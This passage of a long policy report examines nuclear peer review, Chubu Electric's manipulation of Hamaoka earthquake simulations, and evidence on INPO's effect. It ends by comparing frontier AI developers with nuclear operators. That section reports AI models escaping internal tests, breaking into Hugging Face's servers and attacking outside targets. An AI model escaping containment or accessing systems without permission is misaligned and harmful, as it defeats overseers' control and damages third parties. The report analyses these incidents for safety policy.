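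Giving the chairman sole authority over technical evaluations stops the utilities from voting down an unwelcome finding. It also makes the choice of chairman very important. The chairman in 2013 was Shojiro Matsuura (Matsuura, 2013, *New Paradigm for Nuclear Safety*, conference talk). He was independent of the utilities, but he had led the Nuclear Safety Commission from 2000 to 2006 and so came from the system that had failed.

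JANSI also planned outside reviews of its work. One group, including executives from WANO and Électricité de France, would advise on its overall performance, and a second would judge the quality of its technical recommendations. These groups know the subject, but they advise JANSI rather than audit it independently. The tenth-anniversary letter described by the American Nuclear Society (ANS) lists JANSI's achievements, but JANSI's own chairman and president wrote it.

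### How Chubu chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, stands on the coast about 200 km southwest of Tokyo, in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The plant has been idle since 2011, when the government asked Chubu to shut it down. Before it could restart two reactors, Chubu had to show the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the independent regulator created in 2012, that the reactors could survive the strongest shaking likely at the site.

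Engineers simulate a possible future earthquake by combining many small ones. The simulation uses random numbers, so each result is slightly different. Chubu told the NRA that for each scenario it simulated 20 earthquakes and used the one closest to their average.

According to Chubu Electric's interim report on the misconduct (2026), its staff began in about 2012 to produce many sets of 20 simulated earthquakes, perhaps 100 sets, and pick the set they wanted. From 2018 they sometimes searched thousands of simulated earthquakes for one that stayed within the limits they were using for the plant's design, then chose 19 others so that it would be the closest to the set's average.

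In an invented example, the simulated earthquakes range in strength from 800 to 1,600 and average 1,200. An engineer picks one of 1,000 and adds 19 others that also average 1,000. The chosen earthquake is the closest to the average of its set, as the company promised the regulator, but it is a sixth weaker than it should be. The real comparison covers shaking at many frequencies, which makes the trick harder to spot.

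The worse method began after the NRA asked for more caution in May 2018. The NRA told Chubu to take account of a fault near the plant and to assume that earthquakes could start closer to the surface than the company had proposed, so Chubu had to redo its calculations. For some of the later scenarios, staff checked their chosen earthquake with the engineers responsible for the plant's earthquake resistance before adopting it.

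The NRA broadly accepted the results in September 2023, after about nine years of review. When Chubu disclosed the problem in January 2026, the head of its nuclear division admitted that staff had probably wanted to make the shaking look smaller, according to Jiji Press's *Hamaoka plant: was the expected earthquake underestimated?*. In March, Chubu still couldn't say how much the correct figures would differ.

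Its estimate of the number of cases also changed. Documents available in March showed the first method in at least 105 of 225 scenarios and the second in three, although employees recalled using the second in about 80. In September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

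### Who found the manipulation

Chubu's own staff noticed the problem first, and from August 2018 people in the department repeatedly objected that the documents for the NRA didn't describe the real method. Chubu had placed an experienced specialist in the department that June to check such documents, but no rule required approvers to confirm that the specialist's comments had been addressed. Whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The committee linked the manipulation to pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart.

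The NRA received a tip in February 2025, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*. The Independent's *Japan's 'most dangerous' nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* attributes the tip to a whistleblower.

The NRA began questioning Chubu that May, and the department told the company's president that it could explain everything. The department kept giving explanations until October 30, when the NRA asked for the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. Within four weeks, the department told Chubu's compliance office that the reports revealed the first method and that it had no reasonable explanation. Chubu told the NRA in December.

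NRA inspectors found that Chubu had overwritten data during the inquiry, and the NRA's chairman said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications to restart the reactors, and its president and chairman resigned. The company gave the government an improvement plan on November 26 and announced action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked one of them, who was president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay.

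### Whether JANSI should have caught it

JANSI does not appear in these accounts of how the fraud came to light. It would be a little unfair to blame it for missing the calculations, because staff had made them in an office rather than a control room, and the NRA's specialists had also missed the problem for years. But JANSI says it evaluates safety culture as well as equipment. Employees had complained for years that their department was misleading the regulator, and peer reviewers could have asked what happened to those complaints.

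In a speech to JANSI's annual conference, NRA commissioner Sugiyama (2026) doubted that peers could do much about false data, saying that peer review of applications seemed hard to achieve. He also thought it unrealistic for the NRA to assume that applicants might be lying, since a technical review depends on some trust.

Chubu's conduct immediately affected other operators. On January 14 the NRA called in 12 companies and two research institutions for ten minutes to warn them about it, according to the NRA's log of meetings with regulated companies (2026). Another commissioner, Nagasaki (2026), told the ATENA Forum that the case had seriously affected everyone the NRA regulates and that he would watch the industry's response closely.

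Part of that response has come from a different industry body, the Atomic Energy Association (ATENA), founded in 2018. Its work includes a standard process for setting the earthquake a plant must withstand, according to its August presentation (ATENA 2026). A standard would make unusual methods easier to notice, but Chubu's staff had described an acceptable method to the NRA and then used another.

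Chubu's improvement plan addresses this more directly. Outside experts will check whether they can reproduce its future earthquake calculations and whether the company chose a representative earthquake fairly, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). JANSI could arrange similar checks at every utility by having specialists from other companies rerun a few calculations from the contractors' files, without reviewing a whole application. At Hamaoka, a request for those files accomplished in four weeks what five months of questions had not.

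## How much peer bodies improved US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants produce far more electricity and break down far less often than they did when utilities founded INPO in 1979. INPO probably deserves part of the credit. But the NRC also became stricter in the same years, plant staff gained experience, and many plants later got new owners who lost money whenever a reactor stopped. None of the main studies measures how much INPO contributed to the improvement.

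### The record since the 1970s

The usual measure of how well a plant runs is its capacity factor, the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade article by consultants to the industry, puts the US figure at 48 percent in 1971 and an average of 90 percent over the decade to about 2011. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in a draft of *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found similar figures when they measured output against each reactor's design capacity.

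Capacity factor mainly measures productivity. A plant that delays a shutdown for inspection, as Davis-Besse did in 2001, raises its capacity factor. The frequency of scrams is a better guide to safety. In a scram, control rods move quickly into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction, usually because equipment has failed or an operator has made a mistake. The sudden stop strains the plant, and each time, a safety system might fail.

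| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who compiles the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of design capacity | 61% in the 1970s | 92% in the 2000s | Department of Energy |
| Unplanned outages per plant per year, 47 older plants | 7.6 in 1976–79 | 2.8 in 1986–91 | NRC |
| Those that began with a scram | 5.4 in 1976–79 | 1.8 in 1986–91 | NRC |
| Scrams per reactor per year, 103 reactors | | 0.73 in 1999–2009 | NRC |
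| Significant events per reactor per year | 1.64 in 1981 | 0.53 in 1985 | INPO |
| Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor, worldwide | 1990 | About half as much in 2001 | WANO |

The figures for the 47 older plants come from dividing the outage counts in David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), *Learning by Accident?*, by the number of plants and years. The rows cover different reactors and use different definitions, so they don't form a single series, but they all show a trend in the same direction.

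### What else changed

At least six other things could have produced some of this improvement:

- After Three Mile Island the NRC ordered changes to control rooms and training, inspected plants more and required more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s its closer monitoring led to shutdowns of several years at plants it considered unsafe.
- Engineers found and fixed faults in the equipment, and staff got better at running it. Researchers usually credit most of the long rise in output to this kind of experience, according to Davis and Wolfram.
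- Some poorly performing plants closed.
- Ownership became concentrated. Most companies once had only one or two reactors, but by 2011 the three largest owned more than a third of US nuclear capacity.
- Almost half of the reactors began selling power in competitive markets.
- Plants started to refuel about every 18 months instead of every 12, which raises output even if nobody runs the reactor any better.

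Experience is a serious alternative to INPO as an explanation for the improvement at US plants, because output also rose at nuclear plants around the world in the 1980s and 1990s. INPO had no authority over most of those plants, and WANO didn't exist until 1989.

The effects of the NRC and INPO are especially hard to separate because the two organizations had many of the same goals. Both pushed for better training, and the number of training staff in the industry grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants rose by only about two-thirds over the decade.

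Closing the worst plants raises the industry's average capacity factor even if no plant improves. Suppose five plants have capacity factors of 50, 60, 80, 85 and 90 percent, an average of 73 percent. If the two worst close, the average rises 12 points to 85 percent.

Davis and Wolfram included only reactors that were still running in January 2000, so closures don't explain the rise they found. Either reactors improved or later ones ran better from the start. But leaving out closed plants creates a smaller problem, because plants that never improved were more likely to close. The survivors may therefore have improved more than the typical plant of the 1970s.

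### Fewer breakdowns after Three Mile Island

David and colleagues made the most careful comparison of plants before and after the accident. They took all 47 US plants above 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976 and followed them until the end of 1991. The data consist of 5,349 stretches of operation, each running from one outage to the next.

A simple count of outages can mislead, since a plant that is shut for half the year has less time to break down. The risk also varies over time. It is high in the first days after a restart, then falls, and rises again if the reactor runs for a long time. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of operation with a proportional hazards model:

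h(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here h(t) is the risk for a reactor that has been running for time t, and λ₀(t) is the usual pattern of risk after a restart. The term βx adjusts for the time since refueling, the length of the last outage and whether the plant was in its first year. The remaining term, α, has a separate value for each plant in each period. If α falls by 0.67, the risk falls by about half, because exp(−0.67) ≈ 0.51.

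Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91 (95 percent confidence interval, 44 to 54 percent). The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none.

The improvement sped up after 1985, when most of these plants were in or entering their second decade. Earlier research had found that plants learn quickly at first and then more slowly, so with experience alone, improvement should have slowed by then. The timing better fits the changes made after Three Mile Island, because retraining staff and rebuilding control rooms took years.

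The riskiest plants also improved the most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. One would expect this if INPO and the NRC concentrated on weak plants. Some of it may be regression to the mean, the same problem as in the C3RS evaluations. David and colleagues think this highly implausible because the best plants stayed stable. But the only three plants whose estimated risk rose were among the six best at the start, so I would not dismiss it entirely. It can't explain why average risk halved, however, since nobody had picked these plants for their bad records.

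Outages caused by operator error fell by almost four-fifths, from about 1.0 per plant per year to 0.2, while those caused by equipment failure fell by about two-thirds. The larger proportional drop in outages from operator error is consistent with better training having worked, but it doesn't show whether INPO or the NRC was responsible.

David and colleagues didn't try to separate the two. They describe the efforts as led by the NRC and say their results can't show how much these efforts contributed. But one pattern they report supports INPO's focus on management. In 10 of 11 groups of reactors that shared a site and an owner, the reactors had similar records, while reactors of similar design and age under different owners could have very different records. The reactors at Peach Bottom, which INPO had put in its lowest category, were riskier in 1986–91 than any others in the study except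 the two at Turkey Point. So INPO seems to have given its lowest rating to a plant that also did badly on a measure INPO didn't control.

A plant with a low outage risk can still have a serious safety flaw. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the site's other reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, yet its relief valve had the same flaw as the one in the reactor that was damaged.

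### Learning within companies and between them

Even if experience explains much of the improvement, INPO could still have helped by spreading that experience. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, compared the performance of US and French plants. They found that experience improved plants significantly, but that the benefit depended heavily on how each country organized its industry. France standardized its designs and usually put several reactors on one site. US companies bought several types of reactor and often had only one at a site, and their plants performed considerably worse as a result.

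Operators can apply a lesson more easily at an identical reactor on the same site than at a different one in another state. INPO was set up partly to help lessons spread between distant and dissimilar plants, which makes it plausible that American plants gained from it. But Lester and McCabe compared industrial structures, so their results don't isolate INPO's effect.

### What happened when utilities sold their plants

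After states began opening their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors between 1999 and 2007. The new owners had to sell their power at market prices, so they lost money if a reactor ran badly. For a typical plant with two reactors, raising output from 80 to 85 percent of capacity was worth about $52 million a year, almost all of it profit.

The sales allow a much better comparison than the founding of INPO does, because only some reactors were sold. Researchers can measure how much the sold reactors improved and subtract the improvement at the others over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule.

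Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that the reactor sales and the consolidation that followed were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages got shorter. In an earlier draft, which used monthly output for every reactor from 1970 to 2009, they could attribute very little of the increase to companies owning more reactors, so competition seems to have mattered more than size.

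The reactors later sold had done unusually badly in the late 1990s, so they might have recovered anyway. Seven of the ten reactors that had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998 were later sold. Davis and Wolfram got similar results when they left these reactors out, so recovery is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, also used difference-in-differences and found that safety improved after the sales. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. An LSE summary of the research (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer of the more serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they held up across several methods of analysis. In Davis and Wolfram's draft, scrams also fell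 after the sales. The drop was not quite statistically significant, but the data ruled out an increase of more than about 5 percent.

Neither study isolates INPO's effect, because all the reactors belonged to it before and after the sales, so comparing the two groups cancels that effect out. The results do show that INPO had left considerable room for improvement, since a change of owner could still raise a reactor's performance by a tenth after about 20 years of visits and shared lessons.

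Competing companies also helped one another. In 2006 Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana had problems controlling its reactor that forced it to cut power and shut down. According to Reliabilityweb, a manager from Exelon, a competitor, spent a week there giving advice, with his bosses' full support, and the plant used his suggestions successfully over the next year.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares US reactors by how long the government took to review their applications for an operating license. Reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. This is some evidence that the regulator had an effect of its own, since INPO's membership covered reactors with both long and short reviews. But reviews may have taken longer for other reasons that also affected safety, so the comparison doesn't prove that scrutiny made reactors safer.

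### A simulation of INPO's effect

Only one of these studies, Khan's (1998) MIT master's thesis *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, was designed to measure INPO's effect. Khan built a computer model of how information flows through INPO and the industry, then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility to study how learning through INPO affects the utility's performance.

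This thesis is probably the 1998 MIT research that Camacho cites as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. A modeler can isolate INPO's effect by switching INPO off in the simulation, which nobody can do in the real industry. But the result depends on what the modeler assumes about how much a plant learns from a report and how quickly its staff act on it. If the model assumes that lessons prevent breakdowns, it will show fewer breakdowns when INPO sends more lessons. The thesis can explain how INPO might improve a plant, but it is weak evidence that INPO did so.

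### Whether the lack of accidents proves anything

Camacho also notes that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since utilities created INPO. That is correct if "accident" means a meltdown at a large commercial plant. The strength of this evidence depends on how many years reactors ran before and after 1979.

One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown would have been equally likely to happen in any of them. The chance that it fell before INPO existed is then

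P = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the number of reactor-years before INPO and R₂ the number since. The 47 plants that David and colleagues studied had run for about 280 years between them by the time of the accident, judging by when each came online. Smaller and newer reactors raise the total to perhaps 450. If an average of about 95 reactors has run in the 47 years since, that adds roughly 4,500. The chance is then 450 / 4,950, or 9 percent. These are approximate counts, but if R₁ were anywhere from 350 to 550, the answer would still be between 7 and 11 percent.

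So the pattern would appear about one time in eleven even if INPO and the NRC had changed nothing. It is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because utilities founded INPO in response to the accident, so the accident had to come first. If the first meltdown had happened in 1995, utilities would probably have founded INPO that year, and its supporters could still have pointed out that the only meltdown came before it.

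It is fairer to leave out the accident and estimate the risk from the 4,500 reactor-years without another one. If the risk of a meltdown is r per reactor-year, the chance of none in that time is about e^(−4,500r).

| Risk per reactor-year | Meltdowns expected in 4,500 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 450 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 4,500 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | 64% |

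The record makes it unlikely that the average risk of a meltdown since 1979 has been above 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. At that rate, 95 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years, which few people would call safe. We also can't tell from the record whether the risk fell, because it may already have been well below that rate before 1979. Corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant also came close to causing an accident since then.

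### What a fair test would need

Every US utility that was operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so researchers have no comparison group like those at two of the C3RS pilots. The NRC introduced its own reforms within about a year of INPO's founding, so comparing the industry before and after can't separate INPO's effect from that of the reforms.

A researcher could get around this by comparing plants that INPO visited at different times. If the visits help, breakdowns should be less common in the months after a visit than in the months before it, whenever the visit took place. Another approach would be to pair plants that had similar scram records but received different grades from INPO. If the plant with the lower grade then improved faster, INPO's pressure probably contributed. Pairing plants with similar records would also reduce the problem of regression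 to the mean.

Only some of the data needed to measure INPO's effect on plants is public. Operators have to report each reactor's output and outages to the government, and anyone can download Davis and Wolfram's *Replication data*. INPO holds the rest, including the grades, the dates of its visits and its judgment of how well each plant used past lessons. According to Reliabilityweb, INPO also shows chief executives a ranking from best to worst at a closed session of its yearly conference, which supports the claim that they see how their peers are doing. In *Nuclear (Information) Power*, a blogger for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complains that he can't cite any INPO reports on operating experience because they are closely guarded.

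INPO could allow a test by giving independent researchers the grades from the 1980s and 1990s in confidence and letting them publish only the overall results. Most of the managers embarrassed by those grades have since retired, so the usual argument that secrecy keeps people frank is much weaker for old records.

Training may be the easiest place to start. Plants had their training programs accredited at different times in the 1980s, and the NRC's outage records distinguish operator errors from equipment failures. If accreditation worked, operator errors should have fallen soon after each plant was accredited, and equipment failures should have changed less. Well-run plants were probably accredited first, so researchers would need to compare each plant with its own past.

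The startups that haven't joined INPO may eventually provide the comparison group that has been missing since 1980. At first, though, breakdowns at their plants would be weak evidence that membership helps, because their reactors will be smaller and of new designs, and new plants usually have many outages in their first year while staff test and adjust the equipment.

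## Whether frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ten days later its rival Anthropic reported that three of its own models had attacked outside targets during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nuclear utilities founded INPO to keep one company's safety failures from being repeated at another.

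Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like nuclear operators, they are few in number and their systems fail in similar ways. But they compete much harder than utilities did, and no regulator has as much power over them as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear operators. They therefore have good reasons to tell one another about some dangers, but little reason to police one another.

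### What the developers already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies taking part (those four plus Amazon and Meta) and three kinds of information they can share:

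- weaknesses in a model, such as a way around its safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to steal a model or tamper with it;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems, or acting without human direction.

A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its tests. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards) and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures.

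These categories mostly describe models and the people who attack them. They don't clearly cover a developer's own mistakes, such as leaving a test connected to the internet, as happened at Anthropic. A company could still report what its model did as a dangerous capability. Ships' crews similarly report broken equipment more readily than their own errors.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer review in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But they tested models that were already on sale, while an INPO team would also have watched how each company's staff trained and tested its next model.

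There are now several other arrangements, some of them only proposals.

| Arrangement | Companies | What happens with incidents | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Members share weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls and an outside auditor at each company | Voluntary |
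| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; others undecided | Guidelines for reporting incidents | No enforcement powers set out |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (proposed) | More than 120 organizations in the alliance behind it | A central group collects reports, analyzes them and sends out lessons | Members agree to report |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere | Early warnings of serious incidents | Non-binding |

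On December 3, 2026, officials met the six companies that had signed the accord and set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company was to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. An independent committee of each company's board would aim to review compliance by January 31, 2027. INPO also found that boards could be useful, but Philadelphia Electric did not choose Pate, who wrote to its directors. An auditor hired by the company is more like the classification society that certified the Erika.

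SAFE is the closest of these to INPO's work on operating experience. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, which inspired C3RS. SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the organizations affected, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations and tests for others to use. Members would have to report incidents such as an AI system getting into another organization's computers without permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also face deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers (Cybersecurity Dive).

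But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft in August. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models had broken into, helped to write the draft. Without the developers, a reporting system would collect victims' accounts of attacks but not the near misses that developers catch in time.

### Whether the Standards Authority exists yet

On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support." Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

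On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still considering people to run it and had not decided who could join. Reports of the group's name, timetable and duties rely on unnamed sources.

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the planned watchdog would support outside groups that test models before release, set qualifications for auditors, define what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice, and write guidelines for reporting incidents. The planners disagreed about whether it should also test models itself, since some of them thought the government's testing center, CAISI, had too few resources.

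Guidelines would specify what a developer should report, but someone would still have to read the reports, work out what each one means for other developers, and check later that those developers had acted. INPO does all of this for nuclear operators, but the reported plan doesn't assign the job to anyone.

The three companies based their plan on FINRA, a private body that regulates US brokerage firms, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees it. The AI developers had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). The White House then told the three companies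 to find agreement within the industry first. If they go ahead alone, their organization will have FINRA's tasks but no law requiring AI developers to comply.

### How the conditions compare

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes, and all belong to INPO | Yes, but they don't all belong to the same bodies |
| Similar technology and events | Yes, especially for reactors of the same make | Yes, but models change every few months |
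| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, and partly by law | Probably, but rivals may also gain customers |
| Little competition | Mostly | No |
| A regulator behind the club | The NRC can close a plant | No federal equivalent |
| A common insurer | NEIL | None like it |
| Sanctions | Suspension, loss of insurance, pressure on the board | None set out so far |

A handful of developers control most of the market, which makes agreement easier but peer review and confidential reporting harder. An INPO reviewer from a plant in Arizona can inspect one in Pennsylvania that will never compete with his own for customers, while a reviewer from OpenAI would be reading a direct competitor's plans. Removing names from reports would also do little to hide who filed them. HiLo can hide a shipping company among dozens of subscribers, but with three to six AI developers, a short description of the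 model would often identify the company.

The July incidents are good evidence that the technology is similar enough across developers for lessons to carry over. Two companies with different models had tests go wrong in much the same way, and their 2025 exercise had already shown that one developer's tests can run on another's models. Lessons about how to isolate a test should stay useful longer than lessons about how a particular model behaves, which may be out of date within months, when its successor appears.

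Developers would also have to agree on what to report. Engineers could work out how much worse the stuck valve at Davis-Besse might have been, but nobody can yet do that reliably for an AI model that tried and failed to escape from a test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but notes that, as of July 2025, "AI incident" had no agreed definition.

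The comparison is weakest on government oversight. CAISI tests models, but it can't shut down a developer as the NRC can shut down a reactor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue. The federal government has still intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models in the five weeks before mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). A company may fear such improvised action, but it can't easily tell what would trigger it, so the threat gives it less guidance than the NRC's rules give a utility.

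Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. Frontier AI meets several of Trout's conditions for effective insurers, since the customers would be few and large and the possible losses catastrophic. But developers have no mutual insurer like NEIL, and it is unclear who would pay for a disaster. Governments and companies that signed the Paris call asked for laws to settle this, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Until such laws exist, an insurer has less reason to press a developer to make its models safer.

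### When a rival's accident brings in customers

The incentive model for nuclear operators assumed that an accident costs the operator L and each of the others S. AI developers can also win one another's customers. Suppose each rival gains G in new business after a competitor's accident, so that its net loss is S − G. If a developer shares a lesson that lowers the yearly chance of an accident at each of the other n − 1 developers by p, sharing is worth this much a year to it:

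(n − 1) × p × (S − G)

In an invented example, there are five developers, and one has a lesson that would lower the chance of an accident at each of the other four by 1 in 1,000. An accident at one developer would cost each of its rivals $10 billion through a backlash, but each rival would also gain $4 billion in business from customers leaving that developer. Sharing the lesson is then worth 4 × 0.001 × $6 billion = $24 million to the developer that has it, compared with $40 million if no customers moved. If each rival stood to gain $12 billion instead, sharing the lesson would cost the developer $8 million, so it would do better not to share it.

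Whether an accident at one AI developer hurts the others probably depends on the accident. A minor leak of customer data might send customers to a competitor. A disaster that led governments to restrict all advanced models would hurt all developers, so they should be most willing to share lessons about the worst dangers.

The information these developers have shared gives some support for this. By April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). None of the three gains when an outsider copies another's model, so G is close to zero, and none has to admit a mistake to share this information.

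Researchers could test how an accident at one AI developer affects its rivals by looking at the rivals' share prices in the days afterward, as Barnett and King did for chemical companies. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by July 2026, and Google and Microsoft earn so much from other products that their share prices would be a weak measure.

Rivalry also makes delay expensive. A developer that thinks only of itself will adopt a safety measure if

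c + D < dL

where c is what the measure costs, d is how much it lowers the yearly chance of an accident, and D is the business lost to rivals while the measure holds up a new model. Suppose the measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of a $40 billion accident by 0.005, or 1 in 200. It saves an average of $200 million a year, so the developer should adopt it. But if the delay loses it $300 million in business, the total cost is $350 million and the developer will skip the measure.

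If all five developers accept the same delay at the same time, none loses customers to another, so the measure again costs each one $50 million and is well worth having. This is a strong argument for common standards, but it works only if every company that could take the customers joins in. Competitors would also have to agree not to race one another, and antitrust law exists to stop that sort of agreement.

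### What faster sharing would have changed

Faster sharing would not have helped until somebody noticed the problem. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. For several days, Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI did. Closer monitoring of the test would have helped Hugging Face more than any agreement between developers.

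Anthropic's case supports sharing more strongly. Its faulty tests went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. If Anthropic had spotted the first one when it happened and warned OpenAI, OpenAI could have had up to three months to check its own tests. The warning might not have been enough, because the causes differed. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to contain them. But advice to watch such tests closely and stop them quickly would have applied to both.

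Once OpenAI disclosed the breach, other developers could read about it immediately without the help of an industry body, and Anthropic's account followed in ten days. Near misses are slower to become public, because a company that stops a model in time has no victim to notify and little reason to tell anyone. A confidential exchange like SAFE would be most useful for near misses.

Davis-Besse also shows that follow-up matters more than speed, since its staff had received warnings about boric acid for years. If another developer has a similar breach in 2027, it will be useful to know whether that developer read the 2026 reports and what it changed afterward, but no outsider currently has the job of checking.

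### The case for an INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued for the nuclear model in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He distinguishes between two jobs of regulation, learning about new dangers and punishing companies that break rules. INPO does the first, and he thinks AI developers need a similar body soon, before more companies reach the frontier. He would start with the big US developers and add others later.

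Nuclear utilities lend staff to INPO, but Victor accepts that AI companies won't want to lend out key staff or let trade secrets leak. He proposes instead hiring engineers who care about keeping AI under control and paying them well, which would also reduce the risk of rivals spying on one another. But reviewers who leave the industry may fall behind within a year or two because its methods change so quickly.

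He sees enforcement as the larger problem. He says companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear government intervention, and that the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. He concludes that AI companies must build the body themselves. The chemical industry tried that with Responsible Care, with disappointing results, and even INPO needed the NRC's help at Peach Bottom.

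A body that only helps members learn could still be worth having, because developers can benefit from a warning about a badly isolated test without fearing one another. It would probably be less effective when following the warning means delaying a release.

Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* also draws on the nuclear industry, arguing that AI companies are hostages of one another and should act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. This is close to what Rees said about utilities, but Bhardwaj also means that if one developer pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. Utilities never had to neglect their own reactors because another utility was neglecting one. AI developers seem to have reason both to restrain a reckless company, because its mistakes could hurt them all, and to copy it, because they are racing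 against it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed having outside evaluators work inside the companies as another check. Victor thinks they would do a similar job to INPO's but lack the independence that job requires. At Peach Bottom, engineers working inside the plant caught what INPO's visiting teams had missed, which supports Amodei's proposal. But the plant shut only after the engineers went to the NRC, which supports Victor's concern. An embedded evaluator would therefore need the right to take a concern to somebody outside the company who could act on it.

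### Who stays out, and who gets shut out

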